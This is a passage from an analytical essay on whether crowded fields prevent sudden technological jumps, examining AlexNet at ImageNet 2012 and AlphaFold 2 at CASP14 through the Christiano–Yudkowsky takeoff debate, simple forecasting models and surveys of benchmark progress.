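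A sceptic in 2012 could also fairly have replied that none of these tasks was much like ImageNet. The Chinese data set had nearly as many training images and almost four times as many categories, but each image showed a single character on a plain background. CIFAR-10 had real photographs, but they were tiny and covered only ten categories. AlexNet's input images had about 22 times as many pixels as the Chinese characters, and the objects in them could be partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. A method that worked well on characters might still have failed on these images.

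Even so, someone who followed these contests could have judged by September 2012 that a large convolutional network had a good chance of beating Fisher vectors on ImageNet. The year of the win would have been much harder to predict, because it depended on when a team decided to build and enter such a network, and no team had done so in the first two rounds.

The earlier victories did not persuade the field, perhaps because researchers did not expect them to carry over to other problems. Dotan and Milli argue that a contest changes researchers' minds only if they have that expectation, and that ImageNet raised it partly because it was so large. Before 2012, its size had not impressed everyone. Jia Deng, lead author on the paper that introduced the database, recalled critics asking why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when programs couldn't recognise even one well. For its first two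 years, ImageNet ran as a "taster" alongside PASCAL VOC. Vision researchers had therefore undervalued both the method and the kind of data on which it would do best.

AlexNet's approach thus suffered field neglect, since other groups were using it successfully while almost nobody in mainstream vision was. But vision researchers could have built something like AlexNet at most two years earlier than it appeared. For most of their history, convolutional networks could not have won a contest like ImageNet, so the popular picture of an idea that lay unused for decades is misleading.

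### How deep learning reached protein prediction

Leading groups in protein structure prediction were already using the central idea behind AlphaFold 2. They all used co-evolution, the tendency of touching positions to mutate together, to find contacts. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), by a reviewer of the AlphaFold 2 paper who writes as couteiral, traces the idea to 1994, but it worked badly for many years.

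The trouble was that positions can vary together without touching. Suppose position A touches B, and B touches C, and the correlation between the mutations in each touching pair is 0.6. A and C will then have a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, even if they are far apart. A program that looks at one pair at a time may count this as a contact. The solution is to remove the part of the correlation that B explains:

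direct correlation of A and C = (r(AC) − r(AB) × r(BC)) ÷ √((1 − r(AB)²) × (1 − r(BC)²))

Here r(AC) is the observed correlation between A and C, and the other r terms are defined the same way. With these numbers the numerator is 0.36 − 0.36, so the direct correlation is zero and the false contact disappears.

A real protein has hundreds of positions with 20 possible amino acids at each, and the correction has to cover all of them at once. The first methods that could do this, known as direct coupling analysis, appeared around 2010, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) by Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess CASP14. These methods needed many related sequences, and most of the free modelling targets in 2014 had few. According to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi's review of the 2018 contest, the methods therefore helped only slightly in 2014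 and first showed their full value in 2016.

Deep learning entered the field at about the same time. Direct coupling analysis produces a square table with a number for every pair of positions, and a network can treat this table much like an image. Real contacts form patterns in the table, such as a diagonal line where two strands of a protein lie side by side. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group trained a deep convolutional network to recognise such patterns and correct the table. Lupas and colleagues note that deep learning could find high-quality contacts even for proteins with few known relatives. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi calls Xu's paper the closest thing the field had to an ImageNet moment.

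The approach spread within one or two rounds, and other groups were already using it when DeepMind adopted it. By 2018 leading groups were using convolutional networks to predict distances, not just contacts, and Lupas and colleagues report that the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. Xu published his own distance method a few weeks before the 2018 results came out, and AlQuraishi writes that some researchers had expected it to win.

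couteiral remembers the period differently and writes that before 2018 "nobody was doing deep learning in structural biology". David Baker's group, he points out, published its first real deep learning paper in 2019. But couteiral himself names exceptions, including Xu and David Jones, whose networks were among the best at predicting contacts. He discounts them because they fed their networks hand-built statistics about pairs of positions and did not let the networks learn from the sequences themselves.

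Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Deep learning could have been rare in structural biology as a whole but common among the much smaller group of laboratories that led CASP. That difference hardly matters by 2020, because everyone agrees that laboratories had rushed to build on the first AlphaFold. The distinction between hand-built statistics and learned features matters more. It resembles the difference between Fisher vectors and AlexNet, and remained one of the main differences between AlphaFold 2 and its rivals.

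### What the other CASP groups lacked

Most groups in 2018 worked in two steps, as the first AlphaFold did, but used a complicated folding program for the second. AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that this procedure was so entrenched that most researchers couldn't see that the complicated second step was unnecessary. DeepMind's team began with the same procedure, but halfway through the contest they found that a much simpler search worked just as well. They turned the predicted distances into a smooth function whose value was lowest for the shape that fitted them best, then gradually adjusted a starting shape to reduce that value.

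AlQuraishi had gone further by removing the separate second step. His recurrent geometric network, or RGN, was a single network that read the sequence and built the protein's shape piece by piece. Training could therefore adjust every part together, as it later did in AlphaFold 2. John Ingraham and his colleagues developed a similar system, NEMO, at about the same time. Colleagues had objected to AlQuraishi's approach because folding programs usually searched through possible shapes and his didn't.

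NEMO did not enter CASP13, and RGN did poorly in it. RGN did not use co-evolution, a handicap that had grown with the databases of related sequences. CASP's automatic checks also rejected all of RGN's raw predictions because they contained physically impossible angles, so AlQuraishi had to adjust them with another program, which changed their accuracy. On one free modelling target, RGN's overall shape was good, but local errors kept its GDT_TS down to 34.

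By the end of 2018, two important parts of AlphaFold 2's approach therefore existed, but in different laboratories. The leading groups made full use of related sequences but left the folding to a separate program. RGN and NEMO did the folding inside the network but used little or no information from related sequences. AlQuraishi later thought this choice might have been a strategic mistake. The table, based mainly on *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, shows how much of AlphaFold 2 other researchers already had in 2020.

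| Part of AlphaFold 2 | What others had by CASP14 |
|---|---|
| Finding nearby amino acids from related sequences | standard among leading groups |
| Deep networks that predict distances | standard among leading groups |
| Known structures of related proteins as an input | Baker's group, second in the contest, did something similar |
| Repeated use of all the related sequences, not a statistical summary | only simpler versions |
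| A single network trained from sequence to shape | RGN and NEMO, without full use of related sequences |
| Layers that work directly on positions in three dimensions | published methods, and two years of work by AlQuraishi's group |

AlphaFold 2's rivals most clearly lacked two of its parts, repeated use of the full set of sequences and training of the whole system as one network. DeepMind's later tests suggest that the three-dimensional layers were less important. AlQuraishi had a personal stake in single-network training because he was the first to invent it in this field, but Lupas and colleagues also consider it important to AlphaFold 2's success.

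Many rivals also submitted nearly the same prediction for at least one protein, a microbial receptor labelled target T1100. Twelve of the 20 highest-ranking groups submitted the structure predicted by tFold, a public program from the Chinese company Tencent, some of them with small changes. AlphaFold 2 scored about 80 on the target, and the next best groups about 55. Lupas and colleagues had failed for almost a decade to work out the protein's structure from their own laboratory data, and solved it with AlphaFold 2's prediction.

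It is harder to tell whether rivals neglected scale. AlphaFold 2 learned mostly from public data that its rivals could also use. couteiral estimates that training it once would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. The same training would presumably have cost more in 2020, and DeepMind also had to pay for the earlier experiments. Rivals might have been able to afford to train the winning network if they had known what to build, but not to run the experiments that led to it.

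AlphaFold 2's approach was therefore not generally neglected, and deep learning was not neglected within protein prediction by 2020. But few groups had pursued the narrower combination of a single network that learned the final shape from the full set of related sequences. Only about two years had passed since RGN and NEMO appeared, and AlQuraishi's group was already working on one part of the combination when DeepMind finished first.

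## Does a neglected approach in a crowded field count for or against the hypothesis?

AlexNet beat five other teams with an approach none of them had used. Critics of the few-competitors hypothesis can treat this as evidence against it by counting all the teams, while defenders can treat it as evidence in favour by counting only the teams using the winning approach. The defenders' reading fits AlexNet fairly well but AlphaFold 2 badly. It also makes the hypothesis less useful for forecasting, because we could then expect smooth progress in a crowded field only if every promising approach in it were crowded too.

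### The case against the hypothesis

The critic argues as follows:

1. The hypothesis concerns the teams trying to improve a measure, whatever methods they use.
2. Many teams were trying to improve top-5 error in 2012 and GDT_TS in 2020.
3. Both measures jumped anyway.
4. So large jumps also happen in crowded fields, and the hypothesis is a poor guide to them.

Under the hypothesis, jumps are only less likely in crowded fields, so the two contests can weaken it but can't strictly contradict it. The claim that many teams were competing is also much more certain for CASP14 than for ImageNet.

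Christiano's account supports counting every team. In comments on the 2021 debate, he wrote that if a goal is obviously very valuable, many people will work on it, potentially using lots of different approaches. Teams in a crowded field should therefore spread out over the available methods. If only one team in a valuable field pursues a promising method, that is a surprise on his account, regardless of how far the record jumped.

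Yudkowsky used AlphaFold 2 in this way in September 2021, in a long response to Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano had asked for historical examples of a missing ingredient that suddenly made a technology work. Yudkowsky's list included fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers and AlphaFold 2. He said AlphaFold 2 had shocked protein researchers even after the first AlphaFold had shocked them. He supposed that its parts had precedents scattered around AI, but thought that only DeepMind knew how to combine them into something so complicated without an example to copy.

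He also said events had refuted the idea that somebody else would have a precursor 90 percent as good as AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind built it. He attributed this idea to the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the speed of AI progress with him in 2008, and he thought *Takeoff speeds* repeated Hanson's mistake.

The CASP14 scores support Yudkowsky's claim about the precursor. On free modelling targets, the best rival scored about 71 percent as much as AlphaFold 2. Baker's group built a similar system within months, but only after hearing DeepMind describe its approach. This fits Yudkowsky's remark about having no example to copy.

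Yudkowsky also drew the broader lesson that a system with 95 percent of the technology may have far less than 95 percent of the effect. AlphaFold 2 is weaker evidence for this. In DeepMind's tests, removing a single part often reduced accuracy only slightly, so a rival with nearly all the parts would probably have scored nearly as well. No rival had nearly all of them, so the gap in scores came with a substantial gap in technology.

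### The case for the hypothesis

The defender starts from the reason why crowds should smooth progress at all:

1. Teams find the small improvements only in the approaches they pursue.
2. Few teams pursued the winning approach.
3. Nobody had therefore made the small improvements that would have filled in the steps.
4. So the jump came where the hypothesis predicts jumps, in a place with few competitors.

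The evidence from ImageNet 2012 fits each step of the defender's argument. A team that tuned its Fisher vectors learned nothing about training a convolutional network. AlexNet, the only deep network, finished almost ten points ahead. Once most teams had adopted convolutional networks, the winner's lead was small. Researchers had treated convolutional networks as a distinct approach since 1989, so the defender is not inventing a category to suit the result.

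The argument explains why a jump was possible, but not its size. If convolutional networks had been only slightly better than Fisher vectors, AlexNet would have won narrowly, no matter how few teams had tried them. A defender of the hypothesis also needs the neglected approach to be much better, and we can't infer that from the number of competitors.

AlphaFold 2 fits less well because many of its rivals also used deep learning on related sequences. According to the defender, those rivals should have made the small improvements in that approach. They made some, and by 2020 several groups had passed the first AlphaFold, but AlphaFold 2 still finished about 25 points ahead. The defender can reply that AlphaFold 2's real approach was narrower, a single network that learned the final shape from the full set of sequences. Hardly anyone else was pursuing that. But the critic can then ask who decides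 how narrowly to define an approach.

The narrow leads after 2012 are also weaker support for the hypothesis than they seem. A commenter on the 2021 debate suggested that the kind of progress available in a field determines how many people join it. Many join when there are many small, valuable improvements to make, because many people can contribute, but few people can make the improvements when only a few large ones are available. A large crowd would then be a sign of currently smooth progress, not its cause, and would be little evidence about whether a large improvement is still to come. ImageNet fits this account too. AlexNet made further, fairly easy improvements possible, and the contest grew from six teams to 24 in a year.

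A crowd may even make neglect worse. If researchers see the same results and judge them alike, they will all choose the line of work that looks best, and nobody will pursue the second best. ImageNet's yearly workshops helped teams copy good ideas, which should smooth progress within an approach, but they also gave every team the same reason to stay with Fisher vectors.

### Redrawing the field

The main objection to this defense of the hypothesis is that almost every new approach starts with few people working on it. If we count competitors by approach, we can make nearly any jump fit the hypothesis after the fact.

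The commenter who suggested that progress determines the size of the crowd also asked, as an objection, how Christiano's model explains small startups that succeed where large companies have failed. A defender could answer that the field was uncrowded because only the startup was working on its particular problem. But the surrounding software industry was crowded, and the commenter saw no reason to define the field as the problem instead of the industry. The same difficulty applies to the Wright brothers. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general was already somewhat crowded if we include balloons and airships.

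The commenter then imagined a small group that reaches transformative AI suddenly, through an invention called Technology X. In this scenario, thousands of people had been working on AI but few on Technology X. A defender could say afterwards that the hypothesis had held, although it had given no warning.

The number of competitors AlphaFold 2 had depends on how narrowly its approach is defined. If the approach is deep learning from related sequences, most of the leading groups were competing with it. If it is a single network trained to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, there were two earlier published systems, RGN and NEMO. If that network must also make full use of related sequences, DeepMind was probably alone. Any winning program will have no competitors if its approach is defined in enough detail.

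Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar dispute over AlphaGo. Yudkowsky said that companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with access to a corporation's chips was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. Christiano answered that investment in better software was irrelevant because there had been extremely little investment in playing better Go.

This explanation can fit a jump of almost any size. In mid-September 2021 Christiano put AlphaGo only a few years ahead of the trend. A week later he looked at the ratings in more detail. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and DeepMind's later AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five. After allowing for better hardware and flaws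 in the ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead of the trend. He kept the same explanation, although his estimate of the jump was now much larger.

Yudkowsky accepts much of the defender's description but makes the opposite forecast. He thinks technological advances very often come from areas, even within large fields, that had too little investment for several teams to be trying the same thing. When he and Christiano discussed the Atari program EfficientZero, he pointed out that if two years without much effort can excuse a jump there, the research that leads to the most powerful AI might be just as neglected. A defender who attributes AlexNet's jump to neglect therefore has to explain why neglect will become rare later.

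Another commenter thought the choice of boundary caused no problem for Christiano, because narrow fields should be jumpier than broad ones. If a broad field has ten equally important parts and one jumps by 30 points while the others stand still, the average rises by only three points. The critic agreed but doubted that the parts of a field are equally important. If the part that jumps accounts for half of the field's value, the weighted average rises by 15 points. The critic's example was the Manhattan Project, which might be a small jump for military technology on average but had an outsized impact.

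### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered the objection by making his claim about tasks instead of approaches. He said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the state of the art at a task people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money. He accepted that unexpected technologies sometimes leap over the competition, but found it implausible that they account for more than 30 percent of progress. Another estimate in the comments was that big jumps account for roughly a tenth of progress, on a logarithmic scale, in well-studied computer science problems such as optimisation.

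This is a real concession to the critic. Christiano bets against jumps by technologies that few people were working on, so he can no longer excuse such a jump by pointing to how few they were. He can still say that the task mattered too little or that the overtaking was slow.

AlexNet is a clear case of an uncrowded technology that rapidly overtook the state of the art, and redefining the task as image recognition in general hardly changes this. Christiano's remaining defence is that people did not care enough about the task in 2012. In the September discussion, he described AlexNet as the leading example of a deep learning innovation that arrived as a prototype and quickly changed people's views, whereas later advances were bigger but less surprising. In his view, prototypes can produce jumps while a field is small, and such surprises become rarer as the field turns into an industry. This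 is coherent, but he did not say how large a field has to be before a jump like AlexNet's would count against his view.

For AlphaFold 2, a broad definition of the task helps Christiano. The broad task is to find the shapes of proteins, and the state of the art was laboratory experiment. Computer predictions had been worse than experiments for more than 25 years, and anyone could follow their progress in CASP. Deep learning was also common among the leading groups by 2020. But the final step was abrupt. Yudkowsky noted that AlphaFold 2, unlike the first AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding structures.

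Another commenter proposed judging startups by their average return, including the many failures. If that average were 100 percent while the rest of the economy earned 5 percent, something would be wrong with Christiano's model. If it were 10 percent, the successes would look like an ordinary reward for risk. By the same logic, a fair count of neglected approaches should include the failures, such as RGN's poor result in 2018.

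The critic replied that progress can be uneven even when expected progress is smooth. Suppose that every year one team tries a neglected approach with a 1 in 20 chance of raising the record by 20 points. The expected gain is one point every year, but the record stays flat for about twenty years on average and then jumps by 20 points.

### Two crossing curves

In Christiano's account, a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and needs a lot of work to catch up. If it improves faster, it eventually overtakes the old one. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new approach is already ahead, but in a large field people usually notice its progress and invest heavily in it well before then. Christiano gives solar power, digital computers, early automobiles and deep learning itself as examples.

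Suppose the old approach scores 60 points and gains two a year, while the new one would score 40 and gain seven a year, on a scale with no upper limit. The new approach closes the 20-point gap by five points a year, so it catches up in four years.

| Year | Old approach | New approach | Jump if the new approach first enters now | Years of old progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | none | – |
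| 2 | 64 | 54 | none | – |
| 4 | 68 | 68 | 0 points | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 75 | 5 points | 2.5 |
| 6 | 72 | 82 | 10 points | 5 |

If a team enters the new approach in year four, it merely ties with the old one. If nobody enters it until year six, it arrives ten points ahead, even though both approaches improved steadily throughout. In general:

visible jump = (new slope − old slope) × delay between the crossing and the first entry

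Here the jump is (7 − 2) × 2 = 10 points. After the jump, the record's slope rises from two points a year to seven.

In the formula, competitors make the average jump smaller by shortening the delay, since with more teams somebody is likely to try the new approach soon after it becomes competitive. They needn't make either curve smoother, because both are already straight lines. Suppose each team independently tries the new approach about once in twenty years. The average wait is then 20 years divided by the number of teams. With six teams, the wait is 3.3 years and the average jump is about 17 points. With 97 teams, the wait is about two and a half months and the average jump is about one point.

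But the only teams that count are those that would consider the new approach. If 94 of the 97 teams would never try it, the average wait is 6.7 years and the average jump is 33 points. The critic who points to the crowded field and the defender who points to the neglected approach can therefore use the same formula, but they disagree about which teams to include.

We can apply the formula roughly to ImageNet, using the logarithm of the error. AlexNet's lead over the best rival in 2012 was 0.47. Afterwards, the logarithm of the winning error fell by about 0.45 a year, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 a year for the older methods. Dividing the lead by the difference between these rates gives a delay of 1.1 to 1.3 years. A convolutional network would therefore have matched Fisher vectors around the summer of 2011, shortly after the Lugano group described its fast training program.

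This estimate assumes that convolutional networks improved as fast before AlexNet as they did afterwards, when many more teams were working on them. If they had improved half as fast, the crossing would have come in 2009 or early 2010, when ImageNet's training photographs were at best only just available. The true delay was therefore probably between one and two years. Even this short delay was enough to produce a large lead, because the rates of improvement were so different.

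ImageNet does not fit Christiano's claim that people invest before the crossing. Convolutional networks had been winning other contests for more than a year, yet no ImageNet team switched to them until AlexNet had won. Christiano limits this claim to large fields, so he can again reply that computer vision was too small a field.

Protein structure prediction fits his picture better at first. Deep learning was already widespread before AlphaFold 2, and the first AlphaFold was only slightly ahead of its rivals, so outsiders had some warning. From early 2019, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus thought a breakthrough by 2031 was more than 80 percent likely, but they seem to have been surprised that it came so soon.

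DeepMind made its early progress on AlphaFold 2 in private. Christiano allows for such cases, saying that sudden arrivals now come mainly from large private projects, which might put in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything. Progress that is gradual inside the company then looks like a jump to outsiders. AlphaFold 2 probably took more than 20 person-years, since its more than 30 authors would have reached that total by averaging less than eight months each. Christiano thought such surprises were becoming rarer, though he gave no figures. This explanation doesn't depend on the number of competitors, because a private project can surprise a field however many rivals it has.

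### When a new idea changes the slope

The critic also replied that a new idea can break a trend without causing a jump. Progress comes partly from small improvements and partly from new ideas that lead to different technologies. The first version of a new idea is often only slightly better than what came before, because the idea needs a lot of detailed work. The graph then bends upwards instead of jumping. Most of it looks smooth, but extending the old trend past the bend gives the wrong answer.

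In the example above, suppose a team enters the new approach in year four, as soon as it draws level with the old one. Competition then prevents a jump, but a forecaster who extended the old trend would still be 30 points too low in year ten, predicting 80 points when the new approach reaches 110.

Christiano would tell the forecaster to extend both curves. By year two the new approach has risen from 40 to 54, so the crossing two years later is easy to predict. This works only if somebody tests the new approach on the same measure and publishes the scores while it still scores lower. Nobody did so in ImageNet, so an observer had to use results on traffic signs and Chinese characters to guess how well a convolutional network would do on ordinary photographs.

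The two sides are closer here than they first appear. Christiano said this kind of discontinuity seemed broadly compatible with his view. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, but rather unlikely within five. The two sides still disagree about how much warning a new idea gives, which depends on how long the idea is publicly known while it still performs worse than existing methods.

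They also disagree about how often new ideas change the slope. One commenter suspected that new ideas often just keep an existing trend going, and recalled the chip designer Jim Keller describing progress in transistors as a series of S-curves. Each technique improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, and the next one takes over. The overall trend can stay steady even though each part comes from a different idea.

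In a related comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Gwern Branwen argued that the trend stops if the next S-curve doesn't arrive. He said that the tree-search methods behind earlier Go programs had stagnated before AlphaGo, so a line drawn through AlphaGo's result explains little about why progress continued. Astral Codex Ten replied that this was a good point about who deserves credit but didn't refute Christiano's claim of gradual progress. That seems right if the next idea reliably arrives on time. If it arrives late, the record stalls and then jumps or bends.

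Progress in both contests looks more like a bend in the trend than a steady series of S-curves, because it sped up sharply and stayed fast for years. A forecaster who relied on the old trend would have been wrong even if the new methods had arrived without a jump.

### Versions that could fail

A fair test of the hypothesis must define "competitor" and "jump" before the result is known. Suppose a jump is a lead equal to at least five years of the rivals' own progress in raw scores. AlexNet's lead equalled 9.8 years of progress. AlphaFold 2's equalled 5.3 years on the lower estimate, so it only just qualifies. The table applies this definition to four versions of the hypothesis, and adds a version of the crossing-curves claim that needs no definition of a jump. The thresholds are illustrations, chosen with both results already known.

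| Version | ImageNet 2012 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| No jump occurs when at least 20 teams compete | does not apply: six teams | fails: 97 groups |
| No jump comes from an approach that at least five teams used in the previous round | passes: no team had used a deep network | probably fails if deep learning is one approach; passes if single networks trained from sequence to shape are separate |
| No jump comes from a team with less than twice its nearest rival's resources | probably fails: no sign that AlexNet's team had more | probably does not apply: DeepMind's project was much larger than a university laboratory's |
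| No approach used by under a fifth of teams makes a jump on a valuable task | fails if the task was valuable enough | passes if deep learning is one approach; otherwise fails if the task was valuable enough |
| A new approach competes publicly and loses before it takes the record | fails: the first deep network to enter won | passes if RGN counts as an earlier form of AlphaFold 2's approach |

The version that counts teams is the easiest to check, because organisers publish lists of entrants. It is also the most useful to a forecaster, who needs to know only how crowded the field is. But its result depends on how many teams count as a crowd. If five did, it would fail in both contests.

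To test the version of the hypothesis that counts approaches, someone would have to publish a list of approaches before each round and assign every entry to one of them. This would have been easy for ImageNet in 2011, since convolutional networks were already well known. In 2018, a careful observer could have listed AlphaFold 2's approach under either deep learning or single networks, and that choice would have determined whether the hypothesis passed. One remedy is to publish a broad list and a narrow one and require the hypothesis to pass on both. It would then probably fail on CASP14.

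Even a fixed list gives limited warning. A forecaster in 2011 could have said that Fisher vectors were unlikely to bring a jump and that convolutional networks might. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, pointed out during the debate that the number of people working on other methods can affect how soon somebody finds a powerful untried algorithm, but not whether one exists.

A defender could combine the conditions and predict no jump when many teams use the same approach and none has far more resources than the rest. This version wouldn't have ruled out AlexNet or AlphaFold 2, the jumps that started the dispute, because few teams used AlexNet's approach and DeepMind's resources were unusual. The 2014 ImageNet contest is a better test because almost all of the 36 teams used convolutional networks. The winner led by 0.6 points, equal to less than two months of its rivals' progress. The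 prediction held, but this version applies to far fewer situations than the original hypothesis.

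## How much two selected cases can show

People cite ImageNet 2012 and CASP14 in this debate because both had large jumps. The two cases show that a large jump can happen in a contest with several teams, or with dozens. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because people rarely write about rounds in which the winner was only slightly better than the previous winner.

The two cases also leave out uncrowded contests, which are half of the comparison. Suppose 10 percent of rounds in crowded contests bring a jump. The hypothesis is right if the figure for uncrowded contests is 30 percent, and wrong if it is also 10 percent. AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 both come from crowded contests, so they can't show which figure is correct.

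### How easy it is to find two jumps

Suppose somebody searches 100 rounds of crowded contests for jumps, and each round independently has the same chance, p, of containing one. The chance of finding at least two is

1 − (1 − p)^100 − 100 × p × (1 − p)^99

| Chance of a jump in each round | Chance of finding at least two in 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 2% | 60% |
| 5% | 96% |
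| 10% | over 99.9% |

Two examples are therefore fairly good evidence against a rate of half a percent, but they hardly help us choose between 5 percent and 30 percent. However, people looking for examples can draw on far more than 100 rounds. In 1,000 rounds, even a rate of half a percent would produce at least two jumps 96 percent of the time.

### Christiano's 10 percent

Christiano made a similar point in his debate with Yudkowsky about EfficientZero. He said "you just can't win that much by citing isolated events" to which he would have given, say, a 10 percent chance. A critic also needs a view on which those events were more likely and which does no worse on the other 90 percent of cases, in which nothing dramatic happens. Christiano wanted cases of only modest progress to count in his favour.

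We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the two cases should count. To compare two views, we multiply the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities of what happened under each view. Suppose that on a Christiano-like view 10 percent of rounds in a crowded contest bring a jump, and on a rival view 30 percent do. These rates are illustrations, and neither man proposed them for ImageNet or CASP. If we start with even odds, each jump multiplies the odds for the rival view by 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, so two jumps make them 9 to 1. Each quiet round multiplies the odds for Christiano's view by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, so nine quiet rounds are enough to cancel both jumps.

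The two contests had more than nine. ImageNet ran eight times, and CASP14 was the fourteenth CASP. If we leave out the first two rounds of each, which are needed to establish a trend, 18 remain. Suppose AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 were the only jumps among them:

odds for the rival view = (0.3 ÷ 0.1)² × (0.7 ÷ 0.9)^16 ≈ 9 × 0.018 ≈ 0.16

That is about 6 to 1 in favour of Christiano's view. The result depends heavily on the rates we assume.

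| Jump rates on the two views | Odds after the two jumps alone | Odds after adding 16 quiet rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano 10%, rival 30% | 9 to 1 for the rival | 6 to 1 for Christiano |
| Christiano 10%, rival 15% | 2.3 to 1 for the rival | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |
| Christiano 1%, rival 30% | 900 to 1 for the rival | 3.5 to 1 for the rival |

Two large jumps in 18 rounds is a rate of 11 percent, which fits a predicted rate of 10 percent well. A strict version of the hypothesis, under which crowded contests have a large jump once in a hundred rounds, fits poorly even when we include the rounds without one. The data can't distinguish a rate of 10 percent from a rate of 15 percent.

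The quiet rounds probably deserve less weight than the calculation gives them. In ImageNet's last three rounds, so little error remained that a large jump was hardly possible. Without those rounds, the odds for Christiano's view in the first row fall from 6:1 to about 3:1. CASP's flat decade had no jumps, but it is poor evidence that crowds find the small improvements, because the groups found so few. The calculation also treats all jumps as the same size. If a lead as large as AlphaFold 2's is much less likely under Christiano's view than a modest one, CASP14 would count more heavily against that view.

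But the calculation still uses only two contests, which people picked because they had large jumps. A fair sample of crowded contests would presumably have a rate below 11 percent, which would favour Christiano.

### What AI Impacts' survey can add

AI Impacts' researchers studied many more technologies, but they too went looking for jumps. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then studied cases for which they could find data.

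AI Impacts found jumps of more than ten years in 20 of the 38 trends, and of at least a century in 15. Many of these trends were so short or irregular beforehand that a departure from them means little. Only the ten events mentioned earlier clearly broke an established trend by a century or more. On average, such clear breaks made up 1.4 percent of the new data points in a trend. The group says its figures are at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

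Only two of the trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of more than ten years. One is ImageNet, where AlexNet fell short of that threshold, so a leading counterexample to the few-competitors hypothesis appears in the survey as a trend without a jump. The other is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. According to Grace, chess ratings rose so steadily that even a 2008 result only four years ahead of the trend stands out. Many rivals might have produced this smooth progress, but AI Impacts gives no figures for the number of teams writing chess programs.

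The group's published method has no step for counting the competitors in a field. For each jump, the researchers noted details such as the type of measure, the events that seemed to cause the jump and the progress around it. Sorting the 38 trends into crowded and uncrowded ones would require researching the history of each.

AI Impacts' rule for measuring jumps could also make uncrowded fields look smoother than they are, because it misses one kind of jump that we would expect in them. If a record doesn't change for a century and then rises by a century's worth of progress at once, the rule does not count a jump. Nor would it count the sixty-point rises of the imaginary team that returns to a problem every five years, because each new record falls exactly on the earlier trend, even though it looks sudden to everyone else.

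Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and read briefly about each. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called the jump big for 12 technologies, or 24 percent of the sample.

Sempere's judgments were subjective, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. A commenter from AI Impacts noted that the group had studied eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had listed seven of those eight as plausible big jumps, while AI Impacts found jumps in three. He also did not count competitors, so his sample can help estimate how common jumps are but can't show whether having many competitors prevents them.

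### How often benchmarks jump

Machine learning has far more data, because researchers constantly publish scores on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Of these, 654 had at least five record results spread over at least a year. Some benchmarks are scored in more than one way, so the 654 gave 1,079 curves of record results over time, which the researchers sorted by shape with a neural network.

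| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little or none | 378 | 35% |
| Little growth, then a sharp rise | 241 | 22% |

Sharp rises after a flat period are therefore common, but 22 percent is not the rate of jumps as this report defines them, because a late rise can be steep compared with the rest of a curve and still add very little to the score. The data also came from a website, Papers With Code, that had only about a third of all record results, by Ott and colleagues' estimate. Missing records make progress look more abrupt because several small steps then appear as one large one.

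Incomplete data can also hide a jump. Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their example of steady growth, apparently because their curve begins too late to show how much AlexNet improved on earlier methods. They do not compare the shapes of the curves with the number of teams that produced the results.

*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the necessary data. It links around 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the researchers and institutions behind them. According to Ott and colleagues' summary, the jumps came mainly from long-running collaborations between universities and large technology companies. To test the hypothesis, we would also need to know whether jumps were rarer on the benchmarks with more competitors.

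### Stopping once the record falls

Published records may be smoother than the underlying progress. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, argues that researchers often improve a program only until it beats the record, since that is enough for a paper. His example is batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range during training. Greenblatt says that removing it would greatly harm later networks, yet in the paper that introduced it, the best top-5 error on ImageNet fell only from 4.94 to 4.82 percent.

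If Greenblatt is right, a crowd of competitors can smooth the curve of best results without making discoveries any smaller. A team with a large idea publishes once it slightly beats the record, and later teams get the rest of the gain. The curve then looks the way the few-competitors hypothesis predicts, but partly because teams stop early to publish, and that might change. A company that wanted the best possible system and didn't need a paper would have no reason to stop at a small improvement.

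The argument may not hold when researchers can easily beat the record by a lot. Greenblatt thinks they behave differently then, and gives ResNet, the 2015 ImageNet winner, as a likely example. Batch normalization is only one case, from a time when ImageNet's error was already low. One commenter replied that many people will be trying hard to make even tiny improvements before any very powerful AI arrives, so the incentives may not change much.

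ImageNet and CASP probably had less of this smoothing than ordinary benchmarks. Teams couldn't see their rivals' scores before the deadline, so they had good reason to submit the best program they could. If so, blind contests reveal jumps that a series of papers would have divided into smaller steps, which may partly explain why both famous cases come from contests.

### A recent jump on a new benchmark

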